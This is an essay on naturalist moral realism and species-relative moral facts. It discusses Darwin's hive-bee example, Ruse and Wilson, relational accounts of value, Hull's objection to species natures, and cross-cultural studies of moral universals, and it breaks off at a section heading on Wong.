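# Species-Relative Moral Facts in Naturalist Moral Realism

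## What it means to say that moral facts depend on a species

Some philosophers hold that moral facts exist, belong to the natural world, and depend on the kind of creature they concern. On this view, right and wrong for humans depend on what humans need, feel and want, and another intelligent species might have a different morality. Charles Darwin gave an early illustration in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

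### Darwin's hive bees

The remark comes in a chapter on the origin of conscience. Darwin's main claim there is that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He starts with animals that enjoy company, feel some sympathy for members of their group and do things for them. As intellect grows, such an animal begins to remember and compare its past actions. Hunger or fear fades and is hard to recall vividly, while the social instinct is always present. An animal that gave in to hunger or fear against its social instinct will therefore later feel the dissatisfaction that follows any thwarted instinct. Darwin's example is a swallow that deserts its late nestlings to migrate. If the bird could not stop picturing them dying in the cold, it would feel "an agony of remorse". Language then lets the group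 tell each member how it wants them to act, and habit strengthens the tendency to comply.

Darwin's account leaves open what the social instincts lead animals to do, and he uses bees as an extreme example. He observes that various animals have some sense of beauty, though they admire very different things. In the same way, they might have a sense of right and wrong that led them to very different conduct. A thinking bee would still have a conscience, because it would feel that it had done better to follow one impulse than another.

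Taken strictly, Darwin's conclusion about the bees is about psychology. He says they would *think* the killing a duty but does not say, in that sentence, that it would be one. A few lines later he does say that for such a creature one course would be right and the other wrong. But when he returns to the word "ought", he takes it to imply merely an awareness that some rule of conduct exists, however the rule arose. Most people who worry about right and wrong have more than that in mind. In Darwin's sense, to use his own examples, a pointer ought to point, and an insulted gentleman once ought to have fought a duel.

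The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe objected almost at once that Darwin had made moral principles contingent on natural facts about humankind, as Alison Stone explains in *Darwinism and Morality in Frances Power Cobbe (1822–1904)*. Cobbe thought these principles were absolute and would stay the same however we had evolved. Darwin replied in the second edition (1874) that Cobbe had forgotten that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. He also responded to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who felt sure that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way of controlling population. Darwin doubted this because many human societies had practised female infanticide.

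Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man* (2010), shows that these two replies are hard to reconcile. If serving the community justifies what the bees do, then it also justifies infanticide wherever infanticide served the community, which Darwin probably did not want to say. Darwin never explains when a change of circumstances makes different conduct right and when it only makes people think it is right.

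Darwin was more definite in private. Francis Ellingwood Abbot, an American minister, had argued that ethics deals in "objective and universal facts" that are the same for all moral beings. Darwin replied in a letter of 30 March 1874 that he could not see how morality is objective or universal. He wrote that instinct is subjective and creates obligations that differ somewhat from species to species, and he saw no reason why this should change when an animal becomes able to approve or disapprove of its own conduct. The historian Greg Priest takes Darwin to mean that there is no objective ground for calling one species' code more right than another's. William James, who was sent the correspondence by Darwin's sons, read Darwin's reply as a protest against the ideal of "a perfection equally binding on all types of creature", and thought his position sounder than Abbot's.

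A fact might hold for only one species and still hold regardless of what members of that species think about it. Philosophers who believe in species-relative moral facts consider them objective in this sense, but not universal. Neither Abbot nor Darwin considered this combination; both treat moral facts as either objective and universal or neither.

### A rational hive species

These philosophers need the harder case of a creature whose nature differs from ours, and Darwin's example does not quite provide it. He speaks of human beings *reared* like bees and, as Lillehammer notes, does not separate the circumstances outside an individual from those within. Human beings with ordinary human feelings might be miserable if they were brought up in a hive. Real bees are not a suitable example either. T. H. Huxley wrote of the hive in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays* that "Each bee has its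 duty and none has any rights", but he left open whether bees feel or think at all.

Suppose there is a "hive species" with the social instincts of hive bees and the reasoning powers of human beings. Its members talk, argue and do science. They can compare their past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them, so they meet Darwin's definition of a moral being.

They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do. But a worker minds the prospect of her own death only about as much as a person minds missing a train, and feels dread only when something threatens the colony. Each colony has a single breeding queen, many sterile daughters who do the work, and some sons, the drones, who only mate. The winter stores would run out if the drones stayed to eat them, so every autumn the workers kill these brothers. The drones feel the same way about this as the workers do and do not resist. A worker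 who spares one is ashamed of it for years. The queen kills her fertile daughters, because a colony with two queens splits and usually dies.

Members of the hive species also start out indifferent to other colonies and other species. All these dispositions are inborn, so a hive infant adopted by an affectionate human family would still grow up with them. The description does not settle whether the workers would go on killing their brothers if they knew more and thought harder, and Sidgwick's doubt about the superior bee still applies.

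Writers on this subject often invent species like this (Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson used one) so that they can change what a creature cares about while holding its intelligence fixed.

### Realism, naturalism and reasons

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true, and not merely because someone believes them. For a realist, if beating a child for amusement is wrong, it is wrong even in a town where everybody approves.

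*Moral naturalism* is the view that moral facts are natural facts, which we can study empirically. The standard example is the theory that goodness is pleasure. If that were true, we could tell whether a holiday had been good by finding out how much people enjoyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Naturalism* (2006) says that philosophers agree very little on what makes a fact natural. The usual answer is that natural facts are the ones we learn about through scientific methods, but this leaves open what counts as "scientific".

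A fact is *stance-independent* when it holds whatever anyone believes about it. A bridge with a cracked girder is unsafe even if every engineer has passed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a stricter definition, on which the fact must not depend on anyone's beliefs *or attitudes*. Wants are attitudes, so if what is right for a species depends on what its members want, then by the stricter definition it is not stance-independent, and a theory that says it depends on their wants is not a realist theory.

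Usage is not settled enough to decide the matter. Stephen Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, separates four claims that go by the name:

- moral claims are true or false independently of the attitudes people take towards those claims;
- moral claims describe moral facts;
- those facts do not consist in what anyone's attitudes are or would be;
- morality has authority over agents whatever they happen to desire.

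Finlay also remarks that moral facts could hardly be completely independent of attitudes, since attitudes are a large part of what morality is about. That seems right. Whether a joke was cruel depends partly on how its target felt, yet the person who told it can be wrong about whether it was cruel. Such facts count as stance-independent in the weaker sense, which excludes only dependence on beliefs about the matter. This is the natural sense to use here. The drawback is that some theories that count as realist by the first two of Finlay's tests will fail the third, and a strict realist will say that they are realist in name only.

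A creature's *motivational psychology* consists of the desires, emotions and dispositions that move it to act. One such disposition gets a parent out of bed before they have properly heard the baby cry. Human beings and the hive species differ in their motivational psychology but not in intelligence.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an agent's doing something. Thin ice is a reason to stay off the pond, even for a skater who doesn't know it is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts normative reasons with motivating reasons, the ones for which a person in fact acts. The description of the hive above covers what moves a worker to kill her brother, but not whether anything counts in favour of her doing it.

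Naturalism attracts philosophers because empirical inquiry has explained so much that they suspect nothing lies outside the natural world. Realism attracts them because most people treat "murder is wrong" as a description of how things are, not as an opinion. Naturalist moral realists promise what Jessica Isserow (2023), in *Naturalizing Moral Naturalism*, calls a home for morality in the natural world, while still holding that a whole society can be mistaken about morality.

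The thesis is that some moral facts hold in virtue of the nature of a particular species, including its motivational psychology. On this view, a rational species with a different nature could have different moral facts, which would be stance-independent for its members just as ours are for us.

### Three neighbouring claims

Someone might accept everything Darwin wrote about the bees and conclude only that different species would hold different moral beliefs. Among human societies the corresponding view is descriptive moral relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Relativism* presents as an empirical claim about how deep and widespread moral disagreement is. It leaves open who is right. The hive species might believe that killing brothers is a duty and be wrong, as a people might be wrong about the age of the Earth. (Whether the hive's word for "right" even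 means what ours does is a further puzzle, known from the thought experiment of Moral Twin Earth.)

If moral facts depend on a species, a different evolutionary history could have changed the facts as well as our beliefs about them. This matters for a sceptical argument that Lillehammer describes, the contingency challenge. It says that if we had evolved differently, we would have had different moral beliefs even if the moral facts had stayed the same, so our beliefs do not respond to the facts and we should not trust them. The philosopher Richard Joyce presses a version of this argument against Darwin. He argues that if killing one's brother is wrong, it would stay wrong even if we all came to think otherwise, and that with a different evolutionary history we would have thought otherwise. A believer in species-relative facts rejects the assumption that the facts would have stayed the same.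 *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, an essay on the philosopher Sharon Street's related challenge, also rejects it and proposes that evolution has changed which moral tenets apply to our species without distorting our knowledge of them.

The reply that the moral facts changed along with the beliefs is only as good as the evidence that they did. Without an independent account of what the facts depend on, one could excuse any moral error by saying that the facts had changed too. A serious version of the thesis must also allow that a hive species can be wrong about its own morality. Suppose a colony killed a third of its workers every spring because of a false theory about disease. The killing would be a mistake by the standards of the hive species, even if every member sincerely believed the theory.

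Meta-ethical relativism is the cultural view that concerns truth. David Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines it as the doctrine that there is no single true or most justified morality. Species-relative realism also denies that there is one, but it ties each morality to the nature of a species, not to the standards of a society as cultural relativism does.

A second related idea is that one moral law holds for everyone but requires different things in different circumstances. Wong points out in *Descriptive relativism* that societies may differ in their moral beliefs because they must apply the same values under different conditions. A town in a drought forbids people to water their lawns and a rainy town does not, but this doesn't mean they have different moralities. The standard of morality in Darwin's book is of this kind. He defines the general good as rearing the greatest number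 of individuals in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions in which they live, and he would like to use the same definition for human beings and other animals. By this standard, bees in a hive and human families are under one moral law, which does not quite agree with what Darwin wrote in his letter to Abbot.

Utilitarianism, which says that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, can also give different verdicts for two species because their psychologies differ, even in otherwise identical circumstances. Killing a drone who hardly minds dying reduces happiness less than killing a man who is terrified of it, so the same principle may well permit the first and forbid the second. But for the utilitarian, happiness is what matters in both species, and a worker who thinks that only the colony matters is mistaken about that, even if she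 does the right thing. On the species-relative view, the two species need not share any moral principle. They share an account of what makes anything a moral fact, for instance that it depends on what a species' members would want if fully informed, and this account can yield one set of basic principles for us and another for the hive.

Finally, the thesis does not imply that only one's own species matters morally. It concerns what makes it true that anyone's interests count, not whose interests count. If moral facts for human beings rest on human nature, and human nature includes a sympathy that can extend to other creatures, then human morality may require kindness to animals. Darwin thought this sympathy one of the noblest human virtues and expected it to widen until it included all sentient beings. Conversely, someone could believe that a single moral law applies to all rational beings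 and also believe that it protects only humans.

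## How a moral fact can be relational and still be a fact

### Ruse and Wilson's argument

A century after Darwin, the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson took up his idea with the help of modern genetics. Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, argue as follows:

1. Human beings have moral feelings because of inherited biases in the way their minds develop.
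2. These biases are products of the genetic history of one species.
3. Another intelligent species, with another history, would therefore probably start from different ethical premises.
4. So no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species.

Ruse and Wilson call the inherited biases "epigenetic rules". These rules make some things easy to learn and others hard, without dictating behaviour, so people settle on a few of the many ways they might behave. People readily acquire phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but very rarely of guns or electric sockets, which are too recent for evolution to have produced a similar bias. The moral example is sibling incest. Children who live in close contact before the age of about six do not form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even if they are unrelated and their elders want them to marry. This happened in Israeli kibbutzim,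 and in Chinese households that brought up a boy together with his future wife. The children of siblings suffer higher mortality and more crippling genetic disorders, so Ruse and Wilson conclude that natural selection produced the aversion and that formal taboos came later to reinforce it.

Incest is a favourable case because the aversion is strong and the biological advantage is obvious. For fairness and justice, they do little more than point out a resemblance to reciprocal altruism, the trading of help for help. But the argument requires only that inherited dispositions have a large influence on what people find right and wrong, which is hard to deny.

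The third step introduces the imaginary species. Ruse and Wilson suggest that intelligent aliens might consider it highly moral to practise cannibalism or incest, kill their parents, love darkness and decay, or eat one another's faeces. Many animals do some of these things to survive. Ruse (1986) explains in *Evolutionary Ethics* that termites lose the parasites they need for digestion whenever they moult, and get them back by eating each other's droppings. If humans had not descended from savanna apes, they might do the same and feel certain that it was right. The step includes the word "probably" because very different histories might still lead to similar moralities. Ruse and Wilson reject the idea that some set of premises would best favour the survival of any civilised species on any planet, because they see no evidence for it and a great deal against it.

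Ruse and Wilson do not think individuals are free to choose their own morality. The epigenetic rules are "relative only to the species". Human cultures tend to converge in their morality because people with similar biases face similar choices. Ruse and Wilson allow for some genetic differences between large groups of people but expect the similarities to be far greater.

### Does it follow that morality is an illusion?

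The first three steps are about psychology, since by "ethical premises" Ruse and Wilson mean what members of a species feel and think. The fourth is about which moral principles exist, and it can be read in two ways. Either there are no moral principles, only feelings that seem to refer to them, or there are moral principles and they depend on the natures of species.

Ruse takes the first reading. In his own essay he calls morality an illusion that evolution has "fobbed off on us" to make us cooperate. He compares it to séance messages telling parents who had lost sons in the First World War that all was well. Once we know why the parents "heard" the messages, we do not ask what justified them. Ruse then partly withdraws this, saying that the belief that it is wrong to stamp on small children is not illusory in quite the way the messages were, because nearly everyone shares it. He says the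 illusion is that the belief refers to something objective.

The comparison works because we already doubt that the dead send messages. Explaining how a belief arose does not usually show that it is false. Ruse raises this objection himself, noting that our eyes evolved too and the apples we see with them are real. He answers by imagining two worlds that are identical except that God wants us to look after the sick in one and does not care in the other. Evolution would have worked the same way in both, so people in both would believe that they ought to look after the sick. The objective morality in the first world is redundant because it makes no difference to what anyone believes, and Ruse thinks a redundant objective morality is close to a contradiction in terms.

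Ruse's argument is a good one against the targets he names, which are God's will, Plato's forms and G. E. Moore's non-natural properties. It does not work against natural facts about what creatures need and want. Two worlds with the same chemistry and the same human bodies cannot differ in whether arsenic is poisonous to humans, because the chemistry and the bodies determine that. If wrongness consists in some relation between an act and the nature and circumstances of the creatures it affects, then Ruse's two worlds are impossible for the same reason.

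The realist still has to explain why our moral feelings should be any guide to these facts. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which is not always good for the animal. A honeybee drone, for example, passes on his genes by mating but dies in the act. We therefore cannot infer the moral facts from our evolved feelings alone. A realist has to say which natural facts the moral facts are, and then show that moral feelings, perhaps after much correction, tend to match them.

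Ruse also argues against Kantian philosophers, who hold that morality applies wherever rational beings deal with one another. He imagines a society whose members hate each other and think it their duty to do so. They might still cooperate warily, because each knows what to expect from the rest. Ruse remarks that the superpowers managed something similar. The members might even grant one another liberty, but only out of self-interest. Ruse concludes that human morality depends on the contingencies of human evolution and lacks the necessity Kantians wanted for it. A believer in species-relative moral facts can accept all of this, because a contingent result of evolution can still be a fact. For example, it is a fact that human beings have two legs, although they could have evolved differently.

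### Health, poison and colour

A *relational property* is one that a thing has only in relation to something else. For example, a woman is an aunt only in relation to a niece or nephew. Many relational properties vary from species to species. A body temperature of 41 degrees Celsius is a dangerous fever in a human but normal in a hen. Fever is still real, and what counts as a fever doesn't depend on each vet's opinion. Doctors can be wrong about health, as most were about bloodletting for centuries.

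In *Evolutionary Naturalism and the Logical Structure of Valuation*, Richards (2005) accepts much of what Ruse says about evolution but thinks that values are relational facts. Richards uses the death cap mushroom as an example. We call it deadly, as if the deadliness were simply in the mushroom. This is a sensible shortcut for people deciding what to eat, although the mushroom may affect other creatures quite differently. Richards proposes that a full statement of value has the form "w is good with respect to x for y in z", where w is a trait or thing, x a way of functioning, y a creature and z an environment. For example, feathers are good with respect to insulation for penguins in the cold, but they would be no good to a tapeworm in a gut. Once all four terms are specified, the statement is true or false whatever anybody thinks about it.

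Colour is a harder case, because it depends on how things look to someone. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, while many birds have at least four. Richards follows the philosopher Evan Thompson in holding that a surface can have one colour for us and another for a pigeon. The difference can even occur within one person. Richards mentions a subject who had normal colour vision in one eye and only two kinds of receptor in the other. Things that looked green, yellow, orange or red to the subject through the normal eye all looked yellow through the other.

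Ruse and Wilson use colour to make the opposite point. The wavelength of light varies continuously, but people see a few broad bands, and when speakers of twenty languages placed their colour words on a chart, the words clustered around blue, green, yellow and red. Ruse and Wilson call this effect a "beautiful deception". A realist can say that the banana is yellow in relation to human eyes, while an opponent can say that it only seems yellow. Moral facts that depend on feelings would be more like colours than like poisons, since arsenic kills people whatever they feel. To that extent, the analogy with poison makes moral realism look stronger than it is.

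Another difficulty is that people don't usually mean their moral claims relationally. Someone who says that killing is wrong rarely adds "for human beings". Richards compares "killing is wrong" to "she is tall", which he thinks is neither true nor false until we know whom she is taller than. This would leave most of what people say about morality without a truth value, which is a serious drawback and probably an avoidable one. A woman in Lisbon who says "It's noon" may be right without mentioning Lisbon, even if she believes it is noon everywhere on Earth. Likewise, someone who thinks human morality applies throughout the universe could be mistaken about how far it extends and still be right that killing is wrong.

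The comparisons with health and poison remove an objection to species-relative moral facts, but they do not show that such facts exist. Relational facts of the kind Richards describes are very common. He accepts, for instance, that torturing children might be good for the torturer with respect to the pleasure it brings, though he thinks this is trivial compared with all the ways it would be bad for the child, the community and probably the torturer. And the fact that a mushroom will kill you does not by itself mean that anyone ought to stop you from eating it. Richards says that distinguishing ethical values from others satisfactorily would require a naturalistic theory of obligation, which he does not try to supply.

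### Relationalism and relativism

Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong opened a 2008 exchange about how much a species' nature can determine. In *Naturalizing Ethics*, they wrote that "the ends of creatures constrain what is good for them". Even before culture has any effect, human beings want different kinds of shelter, play and friendship from beavers or dolphins. On their view, the aims of morality are internal to the motives of the human species but external to any one person, so morality still applies to someone who does not care about others.

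Ruse commented in *Response to Duke naturalists* (2008), and Peter Railton, a leading naturalist moral realist, in *Naturalism relativized?* (2008). Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong replied in *What Is the Nature of Morality?*. On their account, Ruse shares the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that a moral requirement would have to compel every rational being, and he becomes a sceptic because nothing in nature does that. Mackie's view supplies the assumption missing from the argument about illusion. Flanagan and colleagues agree that no moral imperative binds rational beings "wherever they may be", but they ask why anyone should expect one to, and regard that expectation as a product of one tradition in ethics. If the expectation is mistaken, it may be more sensible to correct the tradition than to give up morality.

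They add that Ruse, as an "intergalactic relativist", ought to accept that human morality is for human beings, and that as a "terrestrial relativist" he has no need to be a radical sceptic. The labels don't quite fit, because in 1986 Ruse had denied being a relativist about human cultures. He later conceded that his view makes ethics relative, though he prefers to call it non-realism. If we had evolved like bees, he writes, the greatest imperative for females would be to throw their brothers out of the house as winter approaches. Someone who believes in species-relative moral facts can accept the bee example, hold that one morality is true for all human beings, and remain a realist about it.

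Ruse also argued that morality would break down if people did not believe it to be objective, and that our biological tendency to believe this is too strong for philosophy to overcome. Flanagan and colleagues reply that if biology gave us such powerful moral dispositions, raising children would not be so hard. They think moral demands move people because these demands are connected with safety, friendship, reciprocity and a sense of belonging. That explanation would still work if we discovered that moral facts hold only for our species.

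From Railton they take the example of oxygen. Some moral facts, they say, might be as plainly relational as the fact that oxygen is poisonous to anaerobic bacteria, which live without it. This is *relationalism*. If N stands for the nature of some creatures, C for their circumstances and M for the moral facts that hold for them, the relationalist believes that there is one function f such that

M = f(N, C).

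A species' nature and circumstances together determine which moral facts hold for it, so these facts can differ between two species only if their natures or circumstances differ. Human beings and the hive species would differ in nature, so different moral facts might hold for them.

Flanagan and colleagues use *relativism* to mean the view that N and C do not settle M. They imagine two communities, a Confucian one that puts social harmony first and another that puts individual autonomy first. Both moralities meet human needs and keep people cooperating. But a morality can guide action only if it rules some options out, so each community has to exclude some that are compatible with human nature. What is true for its members then depends partly on the morality they live by. Flanagan and colleagues accept relationalism but say that it "can't take us all the way".

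Suppose two colonies of the hive species live in the same valley. In one, the workers who gather food eat first, and in the other, the workers who tend the young do. Both colonies thrive. A relationalist can hold that one morality covers both. The function may yield a permission to follow either rule, as long as a colony keeps to one. Existing customs can also count among the circumstances. As Richards points out, driving on the right is good in the United States and bad in Britain because of what other drivers expect, and the same concern for safety explains both.

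This reply is less convincing for ends as basic as harmony and autonomy. A woman who wants to marry against her parents' wishes will not learn what to do from the fact that her ancestors could have founded either kind of society. The relationalist can say that the answer depends on what she and her parents are like now, including what their upbringing has made them care about. But the relationalist also has to believe that there is always a fact of the matter, and I do not think anyone has shown that there is.

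If Flanagan and colleagues are right, the nature of a species only sets limits on its morality, and several codes may be true for different groups within those limits. Some moral facts would still be species-relative, since human nature would rule out codes that the hive species could live by. The three think that many moral statements are true, but *Naturalizing Ethics* takes no position on whether moral properties exist in the sense realists and their opponents debate, so it can't be cited in support of realism. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that naturalist realists such as Railton end up as relativists anyway, because of their own theory of what moral words mean.

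### Dependence on psychology and dependence on belief

Moral facts that depend on what creatures feel and want can be stance-independent only in the weaker sense of not depending on beliefs about the matter. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) distinguishes the question of whether moral properties depend in any way on the states of mind of intelligent beings from the question of whether the truth of moral judgments depends directly on the norms that individuals or societies have adopted. He describes moral properties as "objective, though relational". He believes that no single set of norms is likely to suit all societies, even though the criteria for judging norms are perfectly general.

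The hive species shows how moral facts could depend on what a species' members need and feel without depending on their moral beliefs. Suppose that over many generations the drones come to dread death as much as human beings do, while the colony's moral beliefs stay the same. The workers still think the autumn killing is a duty, and the drones, who have had the same moral education, agree despite their fear. If moral facts for the hive depend on what its members need and feel, the killing may have become wrong without anyone noticing. If instead the drones stayed as they were and a preacher convinced the whole colony that the killing was a sin, it would not become a sin because they believed it was.

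Beliefs about morality can still have effects that matter morally. Workers who have listened to the preacher will feel guilty every autumn, and their misery may be a reason to look for another way of saving the winter stores. In the same way, a man who wrongly believes he has eaten a death cap may be ill with fear, but his fear does not make the mushroom poisonous.

Some mental states are harder than others to separate from moral attitudes. A worker bee's shame at sparing her brother is both a feeling and a moral judgment of herself. If what is right for the hive is what its members would approve of when fully informed, then the moral facts still depend on moral attitudes, though on improved ones. A theory that starts from needs such as food and safety makes the facts depend less on anyone's moral opinions. Railton's theory of value, on which a person's good is roughly what they would want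 for themselves with full information, falls somewhere in between.

A critic may accept the distinction and still say that this is realism in name only. Most people think that torturing a child would be wrong even if human beings had evolved to enjoy it, and a fact that changes with our tastes does not seem to be what they have in mind. The relational realist can answer that the child would still suffer, and that the child's nature counts as well as the torturers'. But the realist must then explain why the suffering matters. If it matters in every possible species, however others feel about it, then at least one moral principle is universal. If it matters only because human beings are capable of sympathy, then torturing the young might not be wrong in a species without sympathy.

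This is the critic's best point. A defender of thoroughly species-relative facts has to accept the second answer, and so accept that there could be moral facts human beings would find horrible. People readily accept that oxygen kills some bacteria and keeps us alive, but few would as readily accept that the wrongness of torture varies by species. A more cautious realist could hold that some moral principles are the same for all creatures that can suffer, while others vary with the species. That position is easier to believe, but it gives up the claim that two species might have no moral principles in common.

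The critic can also object that relational facts lack authority. Railton admits that his kind of realism "may not make morality serious enough" for some people. He discusses David Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it benefits him. Railton's knave understands what justice is and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, but asks "what is that to me?" Railton thinks that a rational person may lack a reason to obey a moral requirement that applies to him. A worker from the hive species who visited a human city could study our morality, agree that killing one's brother is wrong for human beings, and ask the same question without misunderstanding anything.

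## Relative to whom: the individual, the culture or the species, and whose species

A human thief can ask "what is that to me?" just as easily as a worker from the hive species can. If the worker's different motives exempt her from the human rule against killing brothers, it is not obvious why the thief's motives don't exempt him from the rule against stealing. Anyone who thinks moral facts depend on a creature's nature has to say how large a group shares one set of facts, and whose facts apply when a member of one species judges a member of another.

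### Individuals, cultures and species

If moral facts were relative to the individual, the smallest possible unit, they would depend on what each person needs, feels and wants, and a man who wanted only money might have no duties. Two neighbours quarrelling over a fence might find that no rule applied to both of them. People use morality largely to settle such quarrels, so a separate morality for each person would be of little use.

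Relativists have more often chosen the culture. On the view Kagan describes in *Relativism*, people ought, roughly, to conform to the code of their own society. Anthropologists did much to spread the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Ruth Benedict and Margaret Mead among its champions, and in 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. *Styles of Moral Relativism* uses a much older illustration from Herodotus. Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they said no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, what they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to say such things.

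Both peoples in the story think they owe their dead fathers respect, so the story is as good an example of a shared value as of a difference. Making morality relative to culture also has two serious problems. If a society's code settles what is right there, anyone who opposes slavery in a slave-owning society is mistaken by definition. Cultures also overlap, and their members disagree with each other, so it is often unclear which code applies to a person.

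The species avoids the first of these problems, because a whole society can approve of something that is bad for creatures like its members. It also has a more definite boundary. A baby adopted from Lagos into a family in Oslo will grow up with roughly the moral outlook of Oslo, whereas a hive infant would keep her inborn dispositions in any family. (Philosophers who judge an organism by its life form, the characteristic way of living of its kind, choose the species for other reasons.)

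### Hull's objection

The philosopher of biology David Hull doubted that species have natures in the sense this requires. Gold has an essence, its atomic structure, which every piece of gold shares and which explains its melting point. Biologists have had great trouble finding a trait shared by all members of a species and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Hull in its discussion of species, explains why. Even if every member had some inherited trait, mutation, recombination or random drift could eliminate it from some of their descendants, who would still belong to the species by ancestry. For Hull, any trait that all human beings share at some time is an accident of evolution and may not last.

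Hull also asked why people would have to be essentially the same to have human rights. Machery quotes this challenge in *Plea for human nature* and replies that one important notion of human nature is compatible with modern biology. On that notion, human nature consists of the traits that humans *tend* to have because of their species' evolution. Walking on two legs is part of human nature in this sense, although some people never walk.

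This is enough for a doctor or a psychologist, but moral facts are supposed to hold for everyone in the group. If human morality rests on sympathy, and sympathy is only something that people tend to have, it is unclear why a man who has never felt sympathy for anybody has a duty to be kind. One could say that the unit is any set of creatures with a certain psychology, rather than the species. In the formula M = f(N, C), N stands for a nature, and nothing in the formula requires that nature to belong to a biological species. But then human morality would exclude the man without sympathy and include an alien with a human temperament. If the psychology has to match closely enough, each individual becomes a separate unit again.

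David Wong has a better answer. According to a review of his book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the function of morality is to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish, so its reasons must be able to motivate human beings in general, though not necessarily each of them. Traffic rules similarly must suit the reflexes and eyesight of ordinary drivers, and they bind even a driver who doesn't care about accidents. On this account, what is typical of the species matters because a morality is something a population lives by together.

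This answers Hull only in part. It explains why the unsympathetic man still has duties despite human variation, but it makes moral facts relative to the population that cooperates, which need not be a species. Human beings and members of the hive species who ran a town together might need a single morality.

### How much human moralities agree

If human psychology settles much of morality, moral codes around the world should have a good deal in common. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such agreement in anthropologists' records. They were testing the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour would be considered morally good everywhere: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources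 and respecting property.

Their sample was 60 societies from six regions, which earlier researchers had selected to be as independent of each other as possible. There were at least 1,200 pages of material on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that had seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

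The behaviour counted as good in 961 of the 962 observations drawn from 761 paragraphs. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by computer. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family and "birthright" for property, and had the computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs labelled in the archive as being about ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each value appeared.

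| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, estimated by word count | 196 further societies, estimated by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (in the word counts, bravery or generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The figure for fairness is low partly because Curry and colleagues counted only cases in which people divided something to end or prevent a dispute. They left out the ample praise they found for sharing in general. They also found more of the seven values in societies whose records had more paragraphs, which suggests that many of the missing values were present but not recorded.

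The second study adds less evidence than its size suggests. In the original 60 societies, human readers had found family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs that the two studies shared. The word count picked out 579 paragraphs, but the readers had found family values in only 110 of those. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that it does so about equally in old and new societies, so the true figures should be about the same in both. But the estimates for the new societies are between 7 and 19 points lower. A word count also can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad", so it provides no independent test of whether people approve.

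Alfano and colleagues also give some apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and take healers as their heroes. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret these as conflicts between the seven values, as Curry and colleagues did with the Chuuk. That may be correct, but the theory allows that people may condemn one form of cooperation whenever it gets in the way of a larger one, so it is hard to think of a practice that would refute it.

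The hand-coded results are still good evidence against the claim that moral codes vary without limit. If any of the seven behaviours were commonly thought wicked, 60 varied societies would probably have included a clear case. The coding rules did make agreement easier to find, since merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. But if a society had thought family loyalty was shameful, the anthropologists who lived there would presumably have noticed.

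This agreement leaves much open. Curry and colleagues recorded whether a value was present, but not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values clashed. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family. Wong, in a published comment on the study, points out that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father. A coder would count Confucius's view as approving of loyalty to family and could count Xunzi's as approving of respect for property, and both would support the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom adds that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are not obviously about cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that much sexual morality may turn out to concern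 cooperation.

The hive species would do well on the same test. Its members admire workers who help the colony, risk their lives for it, obey the queen and guard the winter stores. They kill their brothers, but for the sake of the colony, and under the theory this counts as one form of cooperation giving way to a larger one. Values this general are therefore compatible with moralities that humans would find appalling. It is also uncertain whether human societies agree because people share a psychology or because anyone who lives in a group faces the same problems. If the second explanation is right, the agreement would extend beyond our species and give no reason to think that moral facts are relative to a species.

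### Wong's case for several true moralities

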